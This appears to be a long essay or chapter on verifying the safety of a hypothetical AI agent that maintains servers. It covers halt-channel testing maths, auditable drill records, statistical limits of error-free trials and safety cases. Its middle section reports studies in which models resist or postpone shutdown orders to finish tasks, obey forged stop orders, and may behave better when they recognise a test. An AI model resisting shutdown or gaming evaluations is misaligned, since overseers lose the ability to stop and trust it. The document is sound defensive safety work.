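Whether a halt leaves the system in a safe state depends on when it happens. For a job such as moving a database, testers should run the job on a practice copy and interrupt it during and after each step. After each interruption, they should check that the records are complete, essential services work and no locks remain. Halting the job at random moments may also expose problems that testers did not anticipate.

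### How often to test

A halt channel is the software, network and accounts that carry out a stop order. Because nobody uses it on ordinary days, it can break without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. For example, a password might expire, or an update might move the agents to servers that the channel doesn't reach.

Engineers measure this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work at the moment someone needs it. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and *T* the time between tests. The chance that the channel breaks between two tests is then about λ*T*. A channel that breaks at a random moment stays broken for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about

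λ*T*/2

This formula appears in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator. It works well when λ*T* is small. If the failure rate is constant, the exact average is

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

If the channel silently breaks once every two years on average, λ is 0.5 a year. With yearly tests, the approximation gives 25% and the exact formula gives 21%. With weekly tests, both give about 0.5%.

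IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides these probabilities into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The strictest, SIL 4, runs from 0.001% to 0.01%.

| Time between tests | Chance that the halt fails when someone needs it | IEC 61508 band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | None; too unreliable |
| 1 month | 2% | SIL 1 (1% to 10%) |
| 1 week | 0.5% | SIL 2 (0.1% to 1%) |
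| 1 day | 0.07% | SIL 3 (0.01% to 0.1%) |

To qualify for a level, a safeguard needs a good enough figure and must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and build it. These bands are for safeguards that people seldom need, and HSE limits the formula to at most one demand a year. The standard has a different scale, based on failures per hour, for a halt that engineers use every week.

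Weekly tests are cheap. If each one stops the invented agent for ten minutes, they take less than nine hours a year.

The least certain number is λ. A company with a new halt channel has no long record of failures, so it has to guess. A year of successful weekly tests doesn't prove that λ is low. A channel that breaks once in two years on average has a 61% chance of lasting a year without breaking, and even one that breaks three times a year has a 5% chance. The rate may also change over time, since software often breaks when someone changes it, so the company should also test the halt after every change to the model, its tools or its servers.

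The approximation assumes that repairs take almost no time. If engineers need a day to fix a broken channel and leave the agent running meanwhile, the weekly figure rises from about 0.5% to 0.6%. Stopping the agent until the channel works again would be safer.

It also assumes that each test finds every fault, which is a bigger problem. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from a maker of industrial control systems, calculates the risk from missed faults separately. Suppose a quick weekly test finds 90% of faults, and only a yearly halt under full load finds the rest. The probability of failure is then about

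0.9 × 0.48% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.9%

This is six times the weekly figure, and most of it comes from the 10% of faults that the quick test can't find. Running the full-load test every month would reduce it to about 0.6%.

### Why a second channel helps less than expected

Suppose the invented company has one channel that stops the agent's software and another that disconnects its servers. Each breaks once in two years on average, and staff test both every week. If the channels failed independently, the chance of finding both broken would be (λ*T*)²/3, which is about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000. (Simply squaring the single-channel figure gives too low an answer, because both channels are most likely to be broken just before a test.)

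But some faults disable both channels. They may rely on the same login service, the same out-of-date list of servers or the same on-call engineer. If β is the share of failures that affect both, Yokogawa's simplified formula, with tests that find every fault, becomes

((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

If a tenth of failures are shared, the chance that both channels fail is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Independent failures contribute 0.0025% and shared causes contribute 0.048%, about 95% of the total. Adding the second channel makes the halt roughly ten times as reliable, whereas fully independent channels would make it more than 150 times as reliable. A third channel with the same shared weaknesses would reduce the chance of failure only from 0.051% to 0.048%.

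Removing shared causes works better than adding channels. If the company cut the shared fraction from 10% to 5%, the total would fall to 0.027%. Testing the channels half a week apart would also roughly halve the total without extra tests, provided that engineers who find one channel broken check the other at once.

The chance that an override fails also depends on how its channels are arranged. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) includes a formula for systems in which both channels must work before anything stops. In this arrangement, the probability of failure is double that of a single channel, or about 1% in the example. Requiring two switches therefore makes a failed halt more likely, although it reduces the chance of an accidental one.

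People often suggest cutting the electricity as a last resort, but a test that only checked whether the grid switch opens would miss two problems. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. It also concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly.

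### Whether models obey stop orders

An orderly halt may rely on the model's cooperation. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would stop when told to. The study inserted a stop request partway through recordings of agents at work and logged each model's response. The model could ask a controlling program to check the request's signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator.

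The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real developers. Testing seven models on each recording, with six wordings and ten points of interruption, produced 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials without the signature check, and another in which they planted forged stop orders in data that the agent read. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

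| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a forged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

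A model that stops for anyone is also a problem, because an attacker who can edit a file could shut down the company's maintenance. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine orders and most forged ones, while Qwen ignored every forged order and nearly half of the genuine ones it couldn't check. Six of the seven models complied more often when they could check the signature. Part of that difference may come from the wording of the request, which in those trials also reminded the model that it could verify the order.

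Researchers disagree about whether models fail to comply with shutdown instructions because the instructions are unclear or because of a drive to finish the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models did not comply even with explicit instructions, and that the results depended on the wording. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* supports the unclear-instructions explanation. It found that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, complied in all 100 runs when given clearer instructions from Google DeepMind. However, a model that disobeyed 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing 100 runs.

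The reasons that models gave in Biyani and colleagues' trials partly support both sides. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. In the developer sessions, 26% put the task first, and 19% agreed to stop but then chose to postpone, which looks like confusion about the options. Doubts about who sent the order can't explain why some models still failed to comply after the check had confirmed it. An AI model sorted these reasons, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

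The company can act without settling this dispute. It can word its orders clearly, sign them, and force a halt if the agent doesn't stop within a set time.

The trials did not test that forced halt. The models' commands never ran, and a model counted as having stopped if it gave the right reply. The trials also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent someone from sending the order. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other AI models estimated the chance that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 95% and 98% for the two benchmarks but 79% for the developer sessions, close to the 81% for real use. The developer sessions are therefore probably the better guide to everyday behaviour, at least for programming work.

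### A test record that an auditor can check

California's proposed duty to demonstrate a shutdown would require evidence that outsiders can examine. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Publishing results may not be enough to let outsiders check them. Simula reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's system card, partly because some depend on the company's internal test software.

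A useful record includes the limits that the company set before the drill and the raw evidence for each result. One for the hypothetical server agent might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Limit set beforehand | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Same as the live system | Match | Digital fingerprints of the model, tools and halt software |
| Conditions | Unannounced, full load | Tuesday, 3:10 a.m.; agent and 12 sub-agents running | Organiser's dated plan and server logs |
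| Notice | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 50 seconds | Monitoring log |
| Decide | 1 minute | 48 seconds | On-call log |
| Send | Order arrives by both channels | Both arrived | Log from each channel |
| Carry out | 35 seconds to the last action | 31 seconds for the agent; one sub-agent still running | Database logs and lists of running programs |
| Credentials | None still work | 0 of 13 worked | Log of attempted logins |
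| Safe state | Records complete, orders working, no locks | All correct | Comparison with a copy made before the drill |

The company failed this drill because a sub-agent kept running. It should record the cause, the repair and the date of a repeat test, and stop the agent from starting sub-agents until it passes the repeat test.

*Safe AI Evaluation* recommends an independent verifier that judges a safeguard using evidence neither the agents nor the safeguard can alter. To check a network block, for example, the verifier would examine separately collected records of network traffic. In the invented company, the logs should go directly to a machine where neither the agent nor the team running the halt system can edit them.

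The auditor should choose the dates of some drills and watch them. The company should also number every planned test in advance so that the auditor can spot a missing result. Otherwise, the company could run ten drills and report only the seven it passed.

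## How much testing shows that serious errors are rare

Drills show whether people can stop the hypothetical agent after something goes wrong, but not how often it makes a serious error. Testers can estimate that by running the agent on realistic copies of the company's systems and counting its serious errors. If they find none, they still have to work out how strongly that result supports the conclusion that such errors are rare.

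### The rule of three

Suppose that each irreversible action has the same probability *p* of being a serious error. Suppose also that trials are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

When *np* is 3, this is about 5%. An agent with an error rate of 3/*n* or more would pass all *n* trials at most 5% of the time. After *n* trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

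The 95% means that an unsafe agent would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The chance that an agent that passed is safe can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely the agent was to be safe before the test.

The rule requires few trials to show that a failure is not common. About 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a trained control program fails less than 5% of the time.

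The invented company needs far more trials. Its agent takes 730,000 irreversible actions in ten years, and the company will tolerate one serious error in that time, a rate of about 1.4 in a million. Showing that the rate is no higher takes 3 × 730,000 = 2.19 million trials without a serious error, or 30 years of normal use.

### What an interlock changes

Suppose interlocks cover all irreversible actions and stop 99% of the harmful ones. The agent could then attempt 100 harmful actions in ten years, and on average one would get through. Its own error rate would have to be below 1 in 7,300.

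| What the company tests | Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no interlock | 1 in 730,000 | 2,190,000 |
| Agent with an interlock | 1 in 7,300 | 21,900 |
| The interlock, using harmful requests | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The agent takes 21,900 irreversible actions in about 110 days, so the 300 tests an interlock needs replace nearly 30 years of evidence about the agent.

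Each result has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are right is only about 90%. But the company's target depends on the product of the two rates, so a slightly worse agent could still meet it with a better interlock. If the product missed the target, the agent and interlock would both pass their tests at most 0.25% of the time.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to combine clean tests of separate steps. With its formula, about 1,280 clean trials of the agent and 1,280 of the interlock would give 95% confidence in the product of their failure rates. The larger test of the agent, with 21,900 clean trials, is still worth having in case multiplying the rates is wrong. If the interlocks were useless, that test would put an upper limit of about 10 on the number of serious cases a year, while 1,280 trials would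 put it at about 170.

The multiplication is valid only if the interlock stops the agent's real errors as reliably as it stops the testers' requests. Suppose the agent makes 10 harmful requests a year, and one of them comes from a mistake in the retirement list, which the interlock also uses. The interlock won't stop that request, so the company has about one serious case a year, more than ten times its target, although both components passed their tests.

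### Good agents can fail the test

A requirement of no errors is hard on good agents as well as bad ones:

| True error rate | Chance of 21,900 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the first version) | Almost none |
| 1 in 7,300 (the limit) | 5% |
| 1 in 73,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 730,000 | 97% |

An agent with one-tenth of the maximum allowed error rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The company could instead allow one error in a longer test of about 34,600 trials, which gives the same 95% confidence. That agent would then pass 92% of the time.

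The company must choose between these tests before it starts. If it planned 21,900 trials, saw one error and only then extended the test to 34,600, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Repairing the agent after the error and still counting the earlier error-free trials would be worse, because those trials tested a different agent.

### Limits from aircraft and cars

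Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would take more than a million years to see a single failure on one machine, and 114 years on 10,000 machines.

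Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't help much. One program that Butler and Finelli discuss failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug.

Programs written by separate teams cannot be assumed to fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When joint failures are very rare, nobody can test for long enough to rule them out. The same difficulty applies to showing that an agent and its interlock will not fail together.

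Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. The server agent takes only 200 irreversible actions a day, and a thousand copies could complete 2.19 million simulated actions in days. But someone has to judge the results, and at 3 minutes each, 2.19 million trials would take 109,500 hours to check, or about 55 years of full-time work. Checking 21,900 trials would take 1,095 hours. A program could do much of the checking, but any trial where it missed an error would count as error-free. If it caught half of the serious errors, the company would need twice as many trials.

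*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule to driverless cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate.

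### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars were in 3. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true average for that distance is 9, the reduction would still be about 85%. There is more data on crashes that caused any injury, with roughly 180 for Waymo's cars against an expected 1,020.

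This is strong evidence that the cars have crashed less than human drivers on the roads where they operated. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US government, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. Its published methods have also been peer reviewed.

The record doesn't establish that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to reach a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over this distance. The distance is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would not meet their threshold. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets.

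The comparison also covers only surface streets in five areas with little snow. It leaves out freeways, which California barred Waymo's driverless cars from using in November 2026. It combines many software releases, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one than the total mileage suggests. Because remote staff sometimes give the cars information, the results reflect the cars and staff together. The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

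### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three leaves out everything the company knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and then update the prior with the test results. But the answer can depend heavily on the prior, and few people can justify all of its probabilities.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that requires an assessor to state only how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the required rate. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. Under that prior, a system that completes a test without failures either just meets the goal or just misses the requirement.

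Let *θ* be the prior confidence, *ε* the goal and *p* the requirement. Each clean trial shifts the odds slightly towards the better system. The assessor starts with odds of *θ*/(1 − *θ*) and needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about

*n* = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

clean trials. For driverless cars with a goal 100 times better than the human death rate, 90% prior confidence reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. Prior confidence of 10% raises it to 476 million.

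Applied to the invented agent, with a goal 100 times better than its required 1 in 7,300, the formula gives:

| Confidence before testing that the agent meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5,500 |
| 50% | 21,700 |
| 10% | 37,900 |

Without an interlock, 90% prior confidence would reduce 2.19 million trials to about 551,000, which is still seven and a half years of use.

The prior has to come from other evidence, such as a formal proof of a simple safety mechanism or the record of similar systems. A company that began 95% confident would need no trials, so an optimistic guess could replace testing. A prior of 90% may be defensible for an interlock that fits on a page, but it is much harder to defend for a new general-purpose model.

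Prior confidence also increases the amount of testing needed after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, a standard Bayesian method needs 1.15 billion miles of driving to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Their conservative method needs 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

### Average skill and reliability

Ordinary benchmarks usually measure a model's average success rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether models succeed every time. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. Most people can answer them easily, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

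The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could get at least one answer right in every group, so they were capable of answering correctly but did not do so reliably.

Part of this gap arises because errors compound over many steps. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and a hundred in a row right 5% of the time. An agent doing long tasks therefore needs a much lower error rate at each step than a good benchmark score suggests.

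The test overstates everyday error rates because Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these would matter less for a server agent. But the test is far too small to show that serious errors are rare. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would show only that models err on fewer than about 1 in 180 such questions.

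### Why AI trials count for less than their number

**Related cases.** Testers often produce thousands of trials by varying a few scenarios. Suppose the company's 21,900 trials are 73 scenarios with 300 variations each. If the variations of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the company effectively has 73 trials, which show only that the error rate is below about 4%.

When test results depend on one another, an assessor should sometimes have less confidence in a system after no failures than after a few. Salako and Zhao (2022) found such cases in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, which examines systems whose failures may come in clusters, for example because a car enters difficult driving conditions. A long run without failures may mean only that the system hasn't met the conditions in which it fails. If the assessor starts with too little confidence,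 more trials without failure can eventually reduce it.

Testing single attempts may reveal little about an agent that keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a risk estimate below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that estimate for only 10 attempts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board to share what they had learned, so the 10-attempt limit is the better guide for them.

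**Changed conditions.** Suppose 5% of the server agent's irreversible actions happen during outages, when it errs once in 100 actions, and no trial included an outage. The agent would make about 36 serious errors a year during outages alone, compared with the 10 its interlock can handle. Choosing trials at random from the agent's real work helps, but the sample may still miss a rare condition.

The rule of three assumes that cases are drawn at random. An attacker searches for an input that causes an error and then reuses it, so an error that ordinary use would trigger once in a million actions can happen every time.

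Deliberate attacks by testers can be much stronger evidence than random trials if they succeed much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. An attack that breaks every system can't distinguish the two. Kaur considers a procedure that makes 90% of unsafe systems misbehave but only 10% of safe ones. If a system doesn't misbehave under this procedure, the odds that it is safe increase ninefold. With an ordinary benchmark, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to get equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and testers seldom know how often their attacks would succeed against a safe system.

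If a model behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, 21,900 clean trials may show little more than that it recognised the test. Kaur points out that this single strategy limits what any number of such trials can reveal. Records of real work, done with interlocks to contain errors, are less open to this objection.

When a developer replaces a model, evidence about the old model applies to the new one only to the extent that the assessor is confident the new one is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a new version of a self-driving car would have to be tested after the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more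 than the old version needed.

The invented company would therefore do better to repeat the 21,900 trials for each new model, which is feasible if a program checks most of the results. It should use new cases each time, because developers may have trained the new model on the old ones.

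## Building and judging a safety case

By this stage the invented company has test results for its interlock, catch rates for its reviewers, records of its halt drills and an estimate of how often the agent errs. No single item shows that the agent will cause at most one serious case in ten years, so a safety case combines them into one argument that other people can check. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. An assessor who didn't write it then looks for weaknesses, and the people making the decision read both the safety case and the assessor's findings.

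### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four parts, which they call objectives, scope, evidence and arguments. Engineers often use slightly different names and add a fifth part for doubts:

- **Claim:** what the case has to establish, such as "no more than one serious case in ten years".
- **Context:** the version of the system, its operating domain and any other assumptions.
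- **Evidence:** test results, formal proofs, operating records and expert judgments.
- **Argument:** the reasons why the evidence supports the claim.
- **Defeaters:** reasons to doubt the claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

The claim in a safety case has to be about outcomes. Showing only that a system follows a standard, or that staff used the best available tests, is not enough, because the system could still be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so an assessor treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

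The argument is the easiest part to leave out. If the company writes "the interlock stops 99% of harmful requests" and attaches a report of 300 successful tests, it still has to explain why the 300 test requests resemble the ones the agent will make. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this gap in a published template for AI, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Many engineers draw their arguments as diagrams, which makes a missing step easier to see.

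Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false. If the agent deletes a live database despite the interlock, the 99% figure is probably too high. Others only weaken the evidence for a claim. If the interlock's programmers wrote all 300 test requests, they may have tested only the dangers they had thought of.

### From Windscale to driverless cars

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move away from detailed rules. Instead, the regulator sets a safety goal and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. Operators know their own equipment best, and rules can fall behind when technology changes quickly.

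Other British industries followed after disasters of their own. Railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and offshore oil companies after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Military aviation and air traffic control use them too.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, applies the method to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards that the manufacturer must consider, but it doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicles are on the road. The server agent's company could count the harmful requests that its interlock blocks. The company expects about six a month, so 20 in one month would strongly suggest that its estimate is wrong.

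### What the AI proposals would have developers argue

Buhl and colleagues focus on catastrophes that the most capable models could cause. In their illustrative case, a developer claims that the yearly chance of its model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough, based on experts identifying the abilities that would make such an event possible and testers checking that the model lacks them. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

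No test can directly measure a risk of one in ten million, so this argument relies heavily on the experts' choice of abilities. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that the sketch would be sufficient for a real system. An argument from inability fails for the server agent, which can delete a database, so the company has to base its case on its safeguards.

Habli and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, start with the whole system around the model. The four linked parts of their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") cover ethical trade-offs, the wider system with its safeguards and people, any models trained for a single purpose, and any general-purpose models. For the server agent, the ethical part would cover a conflict that an engineer might overlook. Keeping every deleted database for 30 days protects the company against mistakes, but customers who asked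 it to erase their records may object.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing simple guards around trained models and resting as much of the safety argument as possible on those guards. In their Assurance 2.0 method, authors and assessors actively search for defeaters and accept a case only when no remaining doubt could change the decision. Like Kaur, Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

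Feakins and colleagues think that most work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name from safety engineering but too little of the method. Engineers work on a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system, whereas AI developers mostly propose to write one when a model is ready for release. In effect, they call the model safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their aircraft too, but they also rely on the many design decisions that made a crash less likely. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in aviation and nuclear power, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out what those industries do.

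The criticism applies strongly to a company that uses an agent, because the company chose the agent's tools and permissions and can explain why it needs to delete databases. The criticism is harder for a model's developer to act on, because nobody can trace most of a trained model's behaviour to particular design decisions the way an engineer can trace a cracked wing to a choice of metal. But developers choose their training methods, and Feakins and colleagues want them to record how safety affected those choices. The paper also disagrees with a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Culture matters more when a model is too opaque to check, because safety then depends more on the people running it.

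### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI began with training, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

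The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the details. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a case has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandboxes contain the model, and how monitors would detect a problem. It then goes through several checks:

- A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
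- Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
- Oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.
- The company keeps a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

In November, OpenAI extended the approach to the whole path from research to public release. A model now needs a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for ordinary work, and another before the public can use it. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI stops the training or withholds the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

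The safety argument changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Containment is much less effective once employees use the model for ordinary work, because they may connect it to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that use begins, testers replay records of past programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release, outside organisations also test the most capable models, and staff review the alerts from internal use.

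The vetoes are sensible because one doubtful leader can stop a run. But every veto holder is an executive of the company that wants the model, so the process depends heavily on the auditors and on the board committee that oversees it.

### A one-page case for the invented agent

The case below covers the agent's first version. All its details are invented.

**Claim.** The agent will cause no more than 0.1 serious cases a year on average, or one in ten years.

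The safety case covers version 1 of the agent, with its current model and tools, maintaining the company's own servers. The agent takes 200 irreversible actions a day, all through the interlock. The case lapses if any part of this context changes.

The argument starts with the 73 harmful actions the agent attempts each year. The interlock lets 1% of them through, which leaves 0.73. A reviewer misses 13.7% of those, which leaves 0.1 a year.

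| Step | Evidence | Main defeater | Assessor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts no more than 73 harmful actions a year | Trials on copies of the company's systems | No trial included an outage, when the agent may err more often | Accept if engineers switch the agent off during outages |
| The interlock stops 99% of them | It stopped all 300 harmful test requests, even though every approver had orders to say yes | The agent could erase data another way, by wiping a disk | Accept once engineers remove that permission and confirm that it is gone |
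| A reviewer catches 86% of the rest | Reviewers caught half of the harmful requests that the company planted | The measured rate is far below 86% | Reject |
| The company will notice if these figures get worse | Monthly counts of blocked requests and missed planted requests | Nobody has to act on the counts | Accept once a named engineer must stop the agent when a count passes its limit |

The approvers in the interlock test were told to say yes because the owner's approval is one of the interlock's conditions. If the 99% included requests that an owner had turned down, the company would be counting that owner's judgment twice.

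If reviewers catch half, the company should expect 0.365 serious cases a year, or nearly four per decade. The claim fails because of one line in the table.

### What would support the 86%

To support the figure, the company would need to plant harmful requests that had already passed all the interlock's automatic checks. These are harder to spot than ordinary mistakes, and a reviewer who sees that a request has passed every check has more reason to trust it. The company would have to mix the planted requests in with genuine work during normal shifts. If reviewers missed no more than 7 out of 100, the company could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of such requests.

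That seems unlikely, because people caught about 14% to 60% of the errors or unrequested actions in the experiments with coding agents and simulated assistants. Anthropic's automatic classifier came closer, stopping 83% of real cases and 89% of staged ones. The company would have 0.12 serious cases a year at the first rate, just above its target, and 0.08 at the second, just below it. But the classifier was not tested on requests that had already passed an interlock, so it might do worse here.

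Reviewers also can't catch a mistake in the retirement list if they rely on it. If such mistakes account for more than 13.7% of the harmful requests that get past the interlock, even a perfectly attentive reviewer will fall short of 86%.

The company has better options than looking for exceptional reviewers. It could meet the target without any reviewer by using an interlock that stopped 99.86% of harmful requests, or by keeping the present interlock and using a better agent that attempted 10 harmful actions a year. In either case, the company could keep its reviewers as extra protection and leave them out of the calculation.

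### How a convincing case can be wrong

**Shared weaknesses.** Suppose reviewers really do catch 95% of the planted requests, so the case appears to pass easily. But 30% of the real ones come from mistakes in the retirement list, which none of the planted requests imitated. The reviewers catch none of those. The company then has

0.73 × 0.3 + 0.73 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.24

serious cases a year, more than twice its target. An assessor could find this problem by listing the data, software and people that each safeguard depends on and looking for anything that appears twice.

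**Evidence from another version.** Suppose the company installs a newer model that makes half as many harmful attempts, about 36 a year. It keeps the old safety case, reasoning that a better model can only make the agent safer. But the new model is also more resourceful, and twice a year it frees up space by wiping a disk with an access key that the old model never found. Those actions bypass the interlock. The company would have about 2.3 serious cases a year, up from 0.73 with the old model. The interlock tests were accurate, but they covered only the route that the old model used.

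**Confirmation bias.** On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems, working with the Ministry of Defence, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would probably have exposed the design flaws that caused the fire by bringing fuel close to very hot pipes. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the ministry still accepted the work.

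At a rate of 0.73 serious cases a year, more than seven times the target, the company using the server agent has a 48% chance of getting through its first year without one. Managers could easily apply the same reasoning and take that year as proof that the agent is safe.

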